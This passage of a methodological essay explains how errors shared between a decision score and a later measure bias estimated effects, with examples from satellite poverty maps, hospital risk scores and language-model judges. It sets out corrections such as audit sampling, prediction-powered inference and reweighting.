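| | Decision score | Measure | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Daytime images, night lights | Daytime images | Daytime images |
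| Labels | Wealth index from household surveys | The same index | Complete |
| Training places | 900 survey clusters | 1,200 survey clusters | 700 clusters |
| Parent model | Image model from company A | Undisclosed | Unknown |

The agency should treat "unknown" as a possible overlap.

Which cases supplied the labels also matters. In *Incorporating remote sensing data into randomized evaluations*, Jack and Ellington give the example of a study that can observe crop types only in its treatment group. If the treatment changes what farmers grow, a model trained on those farms may be more accurate for treated fields than for untreated ones.

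The list should also include versions and dates. Mozer (2026) warns in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that providers often update language models without notice. If a company uses a language model to grade one system's answers in March and another's in June, a change in the grading model between those dates could look like a difference between the systems.

An overlap doesn't show how much error the two models share. They may also share error when the list has no overlaps, as in the earlier case of Google's and Writer's models.

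### Looking for inputs that define the outcome

Sometimes the outcome is itself a formula, and the model's inputs include the formula's ingredients. The model can then make near-perfect predictions by reconstructing the formula. Hagmann and Riezler (2021), in *False perfection in machine prediction*, propose a test for this kind of circularity. It uses a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input, so a researcher can see what each one contributes. The test has two steps:

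1. Fit the model to every combination of inputs, and find the simplest combination that explains nearly 100% of the variation in the outcome.
2. Add the remaining inputs, and check whether their curves become flat lines at zero.

If both conditions hold, the inputs from the first step probably define the outcome.

One of their examples is the search for earlier patents relevant to a new one. Each document in the data had a relevance rating from 0 to 3, based on whether it belonged to the same patent family and who had cited it. Three indicators of these facts explained 100% of the variation in the ratings. Two measures of similarity between the texts explained 62% on their own, but added nothing to a model that included the three indicators.

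Researchers can also test a model whose training data are secret by fitting the curves to its predictions instead of the true labels. Hagmann and Riezler did this with a neural network that had an F1 score of 100%. The F1 score combines the share of relevant documents a system finds with the share of its results that are relevant. The network relied entirely on the citation indicators. When the researchers set these to zero, its score fell to 0%, while a network trained without them scored 75.9%.

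This test would detect the problem if an agency chose households by their roofs and televisions and then measured their welfare with a formula based on the same facts. It would not have detected the problem in Togo, where researchers used a proxy means test both to train the phone model and to evaluate its targeting. Phone records do not contain the household facts used in the proxy means test, so they could not explain nearly all of the variation in its scores. The test also becomes impractical with many inputs. Hagmann and Riezler tested only a few of the strongest in one data set because its 45 clinical measurements have about 35 trillion possible combinations.

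### Measuring effects where none can exist

A placebo check applies the whole procedure to a case where the true effect is zero. For example, an agency can take a map from before its programme began, pick the lowest-scored fifth of villages as if it were going to pay them, and measure them a year later with its follow-up model. In the earlier example, where the two models' errors correlate at 0.6, these villages would appear to gain about 1.6 points relative to the rest, although nobody received any money.

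However, an agency that reused one model with all its errors would pass this test, because the apparent gain would be zero. The test also cannot detect errors the programme itself creates, such as when a charity installs metal roofs.

*Remote Auditing* (2025) uses satellite images from before a trial to check whether assignment was random. If it was, the images should not predict which places received the programme any better than the trial's stated design allows. In Uganda's Youth Opportunities Program, the audit supported the randomisation but flagged risks from selection and missing data. In a school trial in Bangladesh, the images predicted assignment much better than the design allowed, which was consistent with other concerns about irregularities. A trial that passes this audit can still have measurement errors that later differ between the treatment and control groups.

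Mozer suggests testing outcomes that the treatment should not affect. For example, cash cannot change people's ages. If a model estimates age from phone records and its estimates for recipients fall relative to those for non-recipients, the cash has probably changed how recipients use their phones, and a welfare model based on the same records may also be wrong.

Rambachan and colleagues offer a consistency check that compares the effects implied by different features, using survey data from elsewhere but none from the trial. In the earlier example of 200 villages, metal roofs were 80 percentage points more common in villages out of poverty than in poor ones. A programme that raised the share of metal roofs by 16 points implied a 20-point fall in poverty (16 divided by 0.8). Suppose lights at night are also 40 points more common in villages out of poverty, and the programme raises the share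 of lit villages by 8 points. This also implies a 20-point fall. But if a charity had installed roofs and raised their share by 40 points, the roofs would imply a 50-point fall while the lights would still imply a 20-point fall. The disagreement would show that at least one feature was unreliable. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a programme could distort both features to a similar degree.

### The same text under different names

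A researcher can run an exact placebo check on a language-model judge by submitting identical text under different authors' names. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, did this with four of his own texts. The filenames either named no author or attributed the text to Sergey, Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Three judges scored each version 152 times on a scale from 0 to 10, for about $36 in total.

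When a filename named the judge's own model family instead of a rival, the score changed on average by −0.04 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, −0.10 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and +0.05 for Gemini 4 Argon. But Sonnet's small average included large effects in opposite directions. Its own family's name lowered the score of a book extract by 0.56 points and raised that of an exam answer by 0.75. An average over four texts depends heavily on which texts are chosen, so a company with a fixed budget should usually test more texts and repeat each one fewer times.

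Popov's second experiment used 90 texts written by models from the three families. When filenames were neutral, Sol scored its own family's texts 0.34 points higher than expected from the judges' strictness and the writers' quality. Argon scored its family's texts 0.55 points higher, and Sonnet scored its family's texts 0.28 points lower. Labeling those texts with the judge's own family instead of a rival raised the scores by only 0.02 points for Sol and 0.16 for Argon. Most of these two judges' preference therefore came from the texts, and changing only the labels would not have revealed it.

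The test should include a version with no label, to show whether a judge is raising some scores or lowering others. When Chae and colleagues made this comparison, six of their ten judges raised scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for selections labelled as another model's. GPT-5.5 lowered scores for selections labelled as another model's but did not raise them for those labelled as its own.

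The results may not carry over to other tasks or criteria. When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 points out of 10 but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12. Popov's judges gave higher scores to texts with a person's name than to unlabelled ones. By contrast, *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that several models agreed slightly less with statements attributed to either a person or a language model than with unattributed ones.

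The way a judge receives a text can affect whether a name raises or lowers the score. In one of Popov's tests, Claude's name raised a score from 3.56 to 4.25 when the text was in the prompt. In a different setup with uploaded files, it lowered the score from 4.77 to 4.49. A company should therefore run the placebo check with the same software and instructions as its real evaluation.

### Drawing an audit sample

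Measuring the error itself requires observing the true outcome in an audit sample, which the agency should draw at random from both selected and unselected cases. If surveyors visit only paid villages, they can learn that a map understates wealth there, but not whether it does so by the same amount in unpaid villages. A company that audits its chatbot should likewise include drafts that the decision score rejected.

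The people who measure the outcome should not know the decision or the model's number. Experts can grade drafts in random order with the scores removed. People who receive cash know they received it, but the interviewers don't need to know, as in Togo.

The observations should also describe the same moment as M. In the Indian crop-burning study that Rambachan and colleagues reanalysed, surveyors could not time their field checks to the short period between harvest and tilling. If a field burns between a satellite image and a surveyor's visit, the difference between the two records is not an error in the classifier. Finally, the agency must keep the audit cases out of the model's training data.

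### The bias in an estimated effect

Let A be 1 for treated cases and 0 for untreated ones. Since M equals Y plus the error M − Y, the difference between the groups' average measures is

$$E[M \mid A=1]-E[M \mid A=0] = \big(E[Y \mid A=1]-E[Y \mid A=0]\big) + B$$

$$B = E[M-Y \mid A=1]-E[M-Y \mid A=0]$$

If a lottery assigned the treatment, the term in large brackets is the treatment effect τ. The bias B is the average error among treated cases minus the average error among untreated ones. It includes the effect of shrinkage and the term δ from the earlier formula, so B = (k − 1)τ + δ.

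Mozer derives the same result for text outcomes, with the sign reversed because Mozer defines error as the truth minus the prediction. For example, a writing course might teach students to structure essays in a way that changes how accurately a language model scores them. Subtracting the whole sample's average error from every score would not help, because it would change both groups equally. A larger sample would make the estimate of that average more precise but leave B unchanged. The audit must therefore report the two groups' errors separately.

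Sanford, Ayers and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery*, estimate the bias by regressing the error on the treatment. Adding the decision score helps to locate its source:

$$M-Y = a + bA + cS + e$$

Here b is the difference in error between treated and untreated cases with the same score. If the programme does not affect the errors, b is zero. In the example of the charity that installed metal roofs in randomly chosen villages, the model's estimate rose by 10 points and true wealth by 2, so b is 8. The other term, c, is the change in error for each additional point of score. In the village example with correlated errors, c is 0.12. Multiplying this by the 19.6-point gap between the paid villages' average score and the others' gives the bias of about 2.3 points found earlier.

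The two models' errors can be dependent even when the slope is zero, because shrinkage lowers c while shared error raises it. In the village example, the two effects would cancel exactly if M captured 85% of true differences in wealth. If an agency pays every village below a cutoff and none above it, separating b from c also requires assuming that the error follows a straight line. Using a lottery to choose which low-scored villages are paid avoids the need for this assumption.

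### How many cases to audit

Suppose the errors have a standard deviation σ of 8 points, and the agency wants an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 2 points with a test at the 5% level. The number of cases it needs in each group is

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2(1.96+0.84)^2}{B^2} = \frac{2\times 64\times 7.84}{4} \approx 250$$

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. Detecting a bias of 1 point would take four times as many cases, about 1,000 per group. The standard deviation must include both survey noise and model error. If neighbouring villages have similar errors, the agency needs either a larger sample or one that is more spread out.

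The audit should usually sample equal numbers from the two groups, even if the groups differ in size. If the agency pays a fifth of villages and the audit draws 500 at random from the whole country, only about 100 of them will be paid villages. The smallest bias the audit can reliably detect is then 2.5 points, compared with 2.0 points if it draws 250 villages from each group.

A small audit can easily miss a serious bias. With 50 cases per group, the chance of detecting a 2-point bias is about 24%. In Sanford and colleagues' simulation of roads and forests, researchers needed more than 2,500 labelled points to detect a bias of 0.025 with 80% power. Reporting an interval is more informative than reporting that a test detected no bias. With 250 cases per group, the 95% interval extends about 1.4 points either side of the estimate. An estimated bias of zero would be reassuring if the programme's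 measured effect was 5 points, but not if it was 1 point.

### Why an accurate model can still get the effect wrong

Suppose a lottery pays half of 1,000 villages and raises their wealth by 5 points. True wealth has a standard deviation of 10 within each group. The model understates the wealth of every paid village by 2.5 points and overstates that of every unpaid village by 2.5, and it also makes random errors with a standard deviation of 4. Its average error is zero and its predictions correlate with true wealth at 0.90, but the payments appear to have no effect. Without the 2.5-point errors, the full 5-point effect would appear, yet the correlation would rise only to 0.93.

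Sanford and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data on West African forests. A standard model's errors averaged zero overall but varied with distance from the nearest road, so the model overstated how much less forest there was near roads than farther away.

A language-model judge's rate of agreement with people can be just as misleading. Suppose two models each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge agrees with experts on 90% of each model's answers. For the first model, all 100 disagreements are wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its measured accuracy is 80%. For the second, all 100 are correct answers that the judge rejected, so its measured accuracy is 60%. The judge's errors create a 20-point gap between equally accurate models, and calculating agreement separately for each model would not reveal the problem because both rates are 90%.

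*A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (2024) proposes a check for machine translation. It converts a metric's scores to the human rating scale, calculates the metric's error for each translation system, and reports the range of those errors. For the judge above, the errors are +10 and −10 points, so the range is 20 points.

### Evaluating a score after it has changed outcomes

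An organisation may also want to test whether its decision score identified the right cases. As in the earlier hospital example, however, successful help changes the outcomes that the score predicted. Suppose another hospital discharges 100 high-risk and 100 low-risk patients. Without help, 40 of the high-risk patients and 10 of the low-risk patients would be readmitted within a month. The hospital phones every high-risk patient after discharge, and this reduces their readmissions to 10.

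If the hospital evaluates the score on all patients, both groups have the same readmission rate, so the score looks useless. If it uses only patients who got no call, it has no high-risk patients to compare with the others. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, call the first problem outcome bias and the second selection bias. Analysts can sometimes correct selection bias by giving more weight to patients who got no call but resemble those who did, but not if a strict cutoff decides who gets a call, because then every high-risk patient gets one.

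A trial that phones a random half of each group solves the problem. The usual measure of performance is the chance that a randomly chosen readmitted patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who was not readmitted, with ties counting as half. This chance is 0.70 among patients who were not called and, if calls do not affect low-risk patients, 0.50 among those who were. Averaging the two halves gives 0.60, which is too low. Chen and colleagues show that such averages can also favour the wrong model, because a score that gives its highest ranks to the patients whom calls help most can look worse than a less accurate score.

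Using only the patients without calls would discard half of the hospital's data. Chen and colleagues instead reweight the treated patients to represent what would have happened without treatment. In the example, each high-risk patient who received a call counts as 0.4 of a readmission and 0.6 of a non-readmission, matching the rates among high-risk patients without calls. This restores the correct figure of 0.70. A second version starts from the treated patients' actual outcomes and removes the estimated effect of the call. The method averages the two versions, then combines the result with the figure from the untreated group.

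Chen and colleagues compared three ways of ranking prediction models, using data about urinary infections in which they knew each patient's outcome under both of two treatments. With samples of up to 1,000 patients, reweighting produced more accurate rankings than using the untreated group alone, and simple averaging produced less accurate ones.

They also used data from a real trial of follow-up calls to 1,518 discharged patients to test whether a newer risk model predicted readmission better than the hospital's existing index. Reaching 80% power took more than 1,000 patients when the analysis used only the untreated group, but 200 with reweighting. Simple averaging also needed fewer patients than the untreated-only analysis, about 500, so higher power does not show that a method is unbiased.

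The method requires random assignment and good estimates of each patient's risk without treatment. A second model supplies those estimates, so circularity can return. If that model and the score under test both fail to account for the same risk factor, the weights will partly reproduce the score's error, and the score will look better than it is. Chen and colleagues estimate each patient's weight from other patients' data, which guards against overfitting but not against an error that both models share. The hospital should therefore also trace where the weighting model came from.

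## Correcting the model's numbers with independent ones

An organisation that has measured the true outcome for a random sample of cases can estimate the model's average error in that sample and subtract it from the model's average over all cases. The result is right on average even if the measure M repeats every error of the decision score S. Some other methods need no new measurements, but they assume that the model errs in the same way for treated and untreated cases with the same true outcome, and circular use often makes that assumption false.

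### Subtracting the average error

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a large set of cases that only the model has measured with a small random sample that someone has also measured independently. If there are N cases in the large set and n in the audit sample, the estimate of the average outcome is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} M_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(M_j-Y_j)$$

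and its variance is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(M)}{N}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(M-Y)}{n}$$

When N is large, almost all the uncertainty comes from the second term. An error that is the same for every case, however large, adds no uncertainty because the subtraction removes it. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula for averages and call it the difference estimator.

Suppose a judge passes 82% of 10,000 answers, and experts mark a random sample of 400 more. The judge passes 80% of those 400 and the experts pass 71%, so the judge is 9 points too generous and the corrected rate is 73%. The two disagree on 13% of the sample, because the judge passes 11% that the experts fail and fails 2% that they pass. The variance of the error is 0.13 − 0.09², or 0.122, which gives a standard error of

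$$\sqrt{\frac{0.148}{10{,}000}+\frac{0.122}{400}} \approx 0.018$$

or 1.8 points. The experts' labels alone would give 2.3 points, and matching 1.8 without the judge would take about 1.6 times as many labels. The uncorrected 82% has a standard error of only 0.4 points, so it looks much more precise than either, although it is about 9 points too high.

A poor judge can make the estimate less precise than the labels alone. Angelopoulos (2023), in *PPI++*, prevents this with a weight λ:

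$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y_{\text{audit}} + \lambda\,(\bar M_{\text{rest}}-\bar M_{\text{audit}})$$

A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the original formula. In the example, the best weight is 0.73, which gives an estimate of 72.5% with a standard error of 1.7 points. Tuning matters more when the judge is weak. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that tuning typically made intervals 35% to 55% narrower in simulations with judges that were right 60% to 80% of the time.

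In seven applications with real data, Angelopoulos and colleagues found that uncorrected predictions always gave intervals that missed the true value. Correcting the predictions reduced the number of labels needed, but by widely varying amounts. Showing that part of the Amazon rainforest had disappeared took 21 labelled parcels of land instead of 35. An analysis of protein structure needed 316 labels instead of 799, while one of health insurance needed 5,569 instead of 6,653.

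The method makes no assumption about how the model errs, but *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) points out that the predictions must be independent of the data used to correct them. If a company rewrites its judge's instructions until the judge agrees with the 400 expert labels, the judge's errors will be smaller on those answers than on others, so the correction will be too small. An organisation with only one set of labels can use *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which trains models on parts of the labelled data and corrects for their errors without reserving a fixed share of the labels for training.

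### Correcting a treatment effect

To correct a treatment effect, the evaluator needs audit labels from both groups:

$$\hat\tau = (\bar M_1-\bar M_0) - (\bar e_1-\bar e_0)$$

Here $\bar M_1$ and $\bar M_0$ are the average measures among treated and untreated cases, and $\bar e_1$ and $\bar e_0$ are the average errors in the two audit samples. The second bracket estimates the bias B.

In the earlier trial of 1,000 villages, the model's average error (its estimate minus the true value) was 5 points lower in paid villages than in unpaid ones, which hid a real gain of 5 points. If surveyors visit 100 villages in each group, they can estimate this difference in errors. Subtracting −5 from the model's estimate of the effect then recovers the full gain, with a standard error of about 0.95 points. The 200 surveys alone would give a standard error of 1.41 points, so the model improves precision even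 though its own estimate misses the entire effect.

The labels also have to come from the trial itself. Alsharif, Rambachan and colleagues simulated trials in *Causal Inference with Satellite Imagery*, using real forest data from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, with observed outcomes for 250 of 1,000 areas. With only those labels, prediction-powered intervals contained the true effect about 95% of the time, as they should. When the researchers added 1,000 labels from areas outside the trial, with higher or lower forest cover than the trial areas, that share fell to between 77% and 86%.

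Another option is multiple imputation, which Proctor and colleagues recommend for satellite data. The analyst uses a small labelled sample to fill in the missing true values several times, with random variation, and combines the results. In their test on US land data, the method raised the share of intervals that contained the target from less than 25% to more than 90%. In four published studies, the correction changed estimates by −49% to +78%.

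### When some cases are likelier to be audited

An agency may want to survey some villages more heavily than others. Design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed for labelling documents, allows this. It replaces each outcome with

$$\tilde Y = g + \frac{R}{\pi}\,(Y-g)$$

where g is a prediction of Y based on the model's number and other information, R is 1 if an expert measured the case and 0 if not, and π is the probability that an expert would measure it. The analyst then uses $\tilde Y$ in the regression as if it were the true outcome.

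For example, ten villages might each have a true wealth of 34 and a predicted wealth of 30, and the agency surveys one of them at random. The surveyed village gets a value of 30 + 4/0.1, or 70, and the other nine keep 30. The average of the ten values is 34, which is correct, even though each value is wrong for its own village.

The selection probability must be correct. If surveyors meant to visit one village in ten but reached only one in twenty, the average would be 32, and half the error would remain. The probability must also be above zero for every case. An agency can sample low-scored villages more heavily if it records the probabilities. But if it surveys only the villages it pays, no weighting can reveal the errors in the others. Pettersson and colleagues could not apply the method to African household surveys because the survey programme does not publish the probability of selecting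 each cluster. Evaluators of language models may not know the probabilities either. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) treats it as realistic for a person to label only suspicious or borderline answers.

Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 data sets. In one, a language model identified misinformation with 78% accuracy, but the share of misinformation estimated from its labels was off by 9 points, and the 95% intervals contained the true share less than 1% of the time. With 100 expert labels, the corrected estimate had almost no bias, and its intervals contained the true share 96% of the time. Its typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the expert labels alone. For toxic language, where the model was only 57% accurate, adding its labels reduced the typical error only from 5.0 to 4.9 points. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based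 Parameter Estimates* (2025) found that this method performed better than prediction-powered inference on average, but less consistently across data sets.

Unequal sampling can also reduce the number of labels needed. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends collecting more human ratings for the kinds of cases where the judge predicts those ratings poorly. Suppose half of a company's answers are mathematics and half are essays, and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 on mathematics and 0.6 on essays. Splitting 400 labels into 100 for mathematics and 300 for essays lowers the variance of the estimate by a fifth compared with an even split.

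### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculated the most that a judge can add to a random sample of labels. For right-or-wrong scores, no unbiased method can make the labels worth more than

$$\frac{1}{1-r^2}$$

times their number, where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. More verdicts from the same judge cannot raise this limit. In the example with 400 expert labels, r² is 0.45 and the limit is 1.8, which the tuned estimate almost reaches.

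*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives an equivalent rule of thumb, that the fraction of labels saved is about R², the share of variation the model explains. The phone model in Togo explained 0.8% of the variation in food security, so its predictions could replace less than 1% of the interviews.

Dorner and colleagues also proved that r² cannot exceed one half if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the judged model is right. Adding the judge's scores then improves the estimate no more than doubling the number of labels would. This can easily happen when a company grades its newest model with an older one.

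Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge's verdicts are also right 90% of the time. A judge could achieve this by passing every answer, which would give the company no information and save no labels. The most useful judge with that accuracy would reject all the wrong answers and an equal number of right ones, making 100 labels as useful as 180 would be without the judge. Both judges have the same agreement rate, so it does not show how many labels a judge will save.

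Shared mistakes reduce the saving in labels because they lead a judge to mark wrong answers as correct. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, the true accuracy was 70%, and the estimate was 72% from the sibling judge and 52% from the unrelated one. The sibling's verdicts have an r² of 0.22, so adding them to a set of labels is at most as useful as having 1.28 times as many labels. The unrelated judge's verdicts have an r² of 0.30, which raises that limit to 1.43. The unrelated judge is therefore the better choice for a company that will correct the result, although its uncorrected estimate is much further from the truth.

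In Dorner and colleagues' tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, the limit stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little. Llama 3.1 405B then slightly exceeded a factor of two when it judged Llama 3 70B, but not when it judged stronger or nearly equal models.

The factor of two does not apply where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. If the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model, for instance, the limit is eight. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) identifies conditions in which a corrected judge gives a more precise result than human labels alone. This is consistent with the limit, which only caps the saving.

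### Reusing a judge's error rates

A company could save more labels by measuring the judge's error rates once and reusing them for every model it grades. If the judge passes a share $q_1$ of right answers and rejects a share $q_0$ of wrong ones, and passes a share p of a model's answers overall, the Rogan–Gladen estimator gives that model's accuracy as

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_1+q_0-1}$$

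The denominator, known as J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that cannot tell right from wrong.

Error rates measured on one model can be reused for others only if the judge has the same error rates for every model, and self-preference violates this. When the sibling judge grades the unrelated model, it passes 70% of right answers and rejects 90% of wrong ones. If the company applies those rates to the related model's 72% pass rate, it gets (0.72 + 0.9 − 1)/0.6, an impossible accuracy of 103%. With the judge's actual rates for the related model, 86% and 60%, the formula gives the correct 70%. In a less extreme case, the result would be plausible and the mistake easy to miss.

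*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that when a judge's error rates differ between the models being compared, the resulting bias is proportional to 1/J, so weaker judges magnify it. On biology questions, Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.18 when judging answers from Gemma 3 12B, a model in the same family, but 0.53 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. Mistral Large, which comes from another company, had a similar gap (0.09 and 0.38), so Gemma's answers may have been harder to judge for reasons other than mistakes shared within a family. In one biology comparison, reusing the error rates gave a negative difference between the two models with high confidence, when the true difference was positive. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model, which requires labels for each and so saves much less labeling.

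Correcting for one known bias, such as a preference for long answers, also removes some credit for quality if longer answers are better. In simulated rankings, *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that correcting a mild bias did harm once the favored feature's correlation with quality passed 0.22. For a strong bias, the threshold was 0.60.

### Undoing shrinkage without new labels

When labels are unavailable, an evaluator could combine several imperfect measurements and estimate their errors from how they disagree. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) does this, assuming that the errors are independent of each other once the analyst accounts for known features of each case. Models that share training data are likely to violate this assumption by making the same errors, which the method can then treat as correct. The paper recommends methods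 that use labels when researchers can get them and the assumption is doubtful.

Pettersson and colleagues propose two corrections for shrinkage that use only the survey data from which the developers built the map. The simpler one, linear calibration correction, fits the line M = kY + m on surveyed places that the developers kept out of training, and then inverts it:

$$\tilde Y = \frac{M-m}{k}$$

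In the village example, the calibrated map had a slope k of 0.8, so a gain of 5 points appeared as 4. Dividing the 4 by 0.8 restores the 5.

But this also undoes the calibration that made the estimated average wealth of the selected villages correct. A village with a calibrated prediction of 38 moves back to its raw score of 35, although villages with that calibrated prediction have an average wealth of 38. An agency therefore needs the calibrated map to report how poor its chosen villages are, and the expanded map to estimate a programme's effect on them.

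The second correction uses Tweedie's formula, which appeared earlier as a way to shrink noisy scores. Here the sign is reversed, so that it expands predictions that have shrunk too much:

$$\tilde Y = M-\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{dM}\log p(M)$$

where p(M) is the density of the predictions and σ² the variance of the true values around them. If the predictions follow a normal distribution, this gives the same result as the linear correction. If they cluster around two levels, such as one for villages and one for towns, it moves each prediction away from the nearer cluster, which a single line cannot do.

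Pettersson and colleagues tested Tweedie's correction and prediction-powered inference on African survey clusters. They compared wealth in places with and without World Bank or Chinese projects, first using surveyed wealth and then predicted wealth. The uncorrected predictions missed the survey-based difference by 0.69 index points on average, and Tweedie's correction reduced this to 0.57. Prediction-powered inference did worse when fresh surveys covered 10% of the places (0.73), but better when they covered many more. But the funders had not used the map to choose where to work, so the test does not show how well the corrections work when the same map guides decisions and measures their outcomes.

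Both corrections assume that M is unrelated to treatment among cases with the same true outcome:

$$M \perp A \mid Y$$

Suppose two villages both have a true wealth of 40, but a map scores one at 36 and the other at 45. An agency that pays villages scored below 40.6 pays only the first. If the follow-up map's errors correlate with the first map's at 0.6, it will put the first village at about 37.6 and the second at 43, even if the money had no effect. Stretching the scale widens this false gap. Dividing by a slope of 0.8, for example, turns a false difference of 2.3 points into 2.9.

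A lottery among the selected villages makes the two groups' errors equal at the start, but the slope can still be wrong because selection changes it. In Togo, the phone models explained 14.3% of the variation in the proxy means test before selection and 4.9% among the people selected. If both models were calibrated, those figures would also be their slopes. An evaluator who divided the estimated effect by 0.143 instead of 0.049 would recover only about a third of the true effect. Dividing by 0.049 would multiply the standard error by about 20.

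### Images and the Smartcard trial

Rambachan and colleagues developed an estimator for trials in which nobody has measured the outcome. It compares how the programme changed the images with how the outcome changes them in survey data from elsewhere. For a yes-or-no outcome and no other variables to adjust for, it is

$$\tau = \frac{E[H \mid A=1,\text{trial}]-E[H \mid A=0,\text{trial}]}{E[H \mid Y=1,\text{survey}]-E[H \mid Y=0,\text{survey}]}$$

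where H is any number computed from the image that helps to predict the outcome. In the earlier examples of metal roofs and crop burning, H was a single yes-or-no feature. With thousands of features, the most precise H combines predictions of the outcome, of who received the programme, and of which cases belong to the trial. A poor choice of H costs precision but does not bias the estimate in a large sample. If H barely predicts the outcome, the denominator is close to zero and the estimate is useless, which researchers can check in advance.

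The researchers tested the estimator on an experiment by Muralidharan and colleagues in Andhra Pradesh, India, where some areas received biometric payment cards (Smartcards) earlier than others. The outcomes were three measures of village poverty from 2012–2013. According to the full data, for example, early Smartcards lowered the share of villages with low consumption by about 7 percentage points. The image data consisted of night lights from 2012 to 2020 and 4,000 features from 2019 satellite images.

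Rambachan and colleagues first deleted the outcomes of a random half of the villages in the experiment. For all three measures, the estimator gave effects similar in size to those from the full data and with the same sign, and the intervals were about as narrow or narrower. They calculated that surveying only half the villages would have saved $3.6 million, at 50 cents a person. They then deleted the outcomes of every treated village and again got similar results. Prediction-powered inference cannot be used in that case because it requires labels from both treated and untreated villages.

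The estimator depends on two assumptions. A given level of poverty must produce the same distribution of images in the trial as in the survey data, and the programme must affect the images only by changing poverty. The second is unnecessary if the survey data include both treated and untreated places. Both looked plausible for the Smartcards when the researchers compared images of villages with the same poverty status, but that comparison required the outcomes that the method is meant to replace.

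Alsharif and colleagues found that the estimator was also more precise than prediction-powered inference when some outcomes were available. With 250 labelled areas, its standard error was about 0.033, compared with 0.040. But they built both assumptions into the simulation, so it shows only how much precision improves when those assumptions hold.

Selecting villages from images can violate the first assumption even with a lottery. Suppose an agency admits only villages without metal roofs, some of which have already escaped poverty. In the survey data, 90% of villages out of poverty have metal roofs, but none of those in the programme do at the start. If the payments lift 20% of villages out of poverty and only half of those replace their roofs within a year, the share with metal roofs rises by 10 points. Dividing by the 0.8 from the survey data gives an effect of 12.5 points instead of 20.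 To get the right denominator, the agency would have to survey villages selected in the same way, and it might as well use those surveys to estimate the effect directly.

The table compares the main methods.

| Method | Data needed | Key assumption | How circular use can break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-powered inference | Random labels, from both groups for an effect | Labels represent the cases and did not shape the model | The agency surveys only the cases it selected, or tunes the model on the audit |
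| Design-based supervised learning | Labels with recorded sampling probabilities | Probabilities are correct and above zero | Rejected cases have no chance of an audit |
| Reused judge error rates | Labels for one model | The judge errs equally often for every model | The judge passes more of its relatives' wrong answers |
| Several imperfect measurements | No labels | Errors are independent, given known features | The models come from one family or share training data |
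| Linear calibration | Survey data from the map's developers | One line relates M to Y, whatever the treatment | Treated cases have lower errors because a related score chose them |
| Tweedie correction | The map's predictions and the size of its errors | M is unrelated to treatment, given Y | The same, or the programme changes the image directly |
| Remotely sensed outcome estimator | Images from the trial, and outcomes with images from elsewhere | Poverty looks the same in both places, and the programme changes images only through poverty | The agency chose villages for how they look |

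## Keeping the measurement independent from the start

Statistical correction works better, and usually needs fewer labels, when the measure shares little error with the decision score. An organisation can reduce this shared error by replacing the judge, measuring a different outcome, or setting the evaluation rules before seeing any results. Replacing the judge is the easiest option but usually reduces the shared error least.

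### A judge from another company

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the three pairs of judges with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a similar pattern in six stronger models that had to pick the better of two answers. The average error correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. Between these strong models and five small open ones, it was only 0.07. Errors were therefore much less correlated between models of different ability than between strong models from different companies, but the small models were right only 66% of the time.

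Mistakes in the reference answers may account for part of the correlation between strong models. If the reference lists the wrong answer as better, accurate judges will all appear wrong on that item. Suppose two judges are each right 95% of the time and err independently, but 3% of the reference answers are wrong. Their measured errors would correlate at 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that random mistakes in the labels barely affected their results for the small models, but those models make so many real errors that a few false ones have little effect.

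### Why more judges remove only part of the error

Suppose each of K judges has errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges correlate at $\bar\rho$. The variance of the panel's average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\bar\rho+\frac{1-\bar\rho}{K}\right)$$

Adding judges shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first, which comes from the errors that the judges share. The panel is worth

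$$K_{\text{eff}}=\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent judges, and this number can never exceed $1/\bar\rho$.

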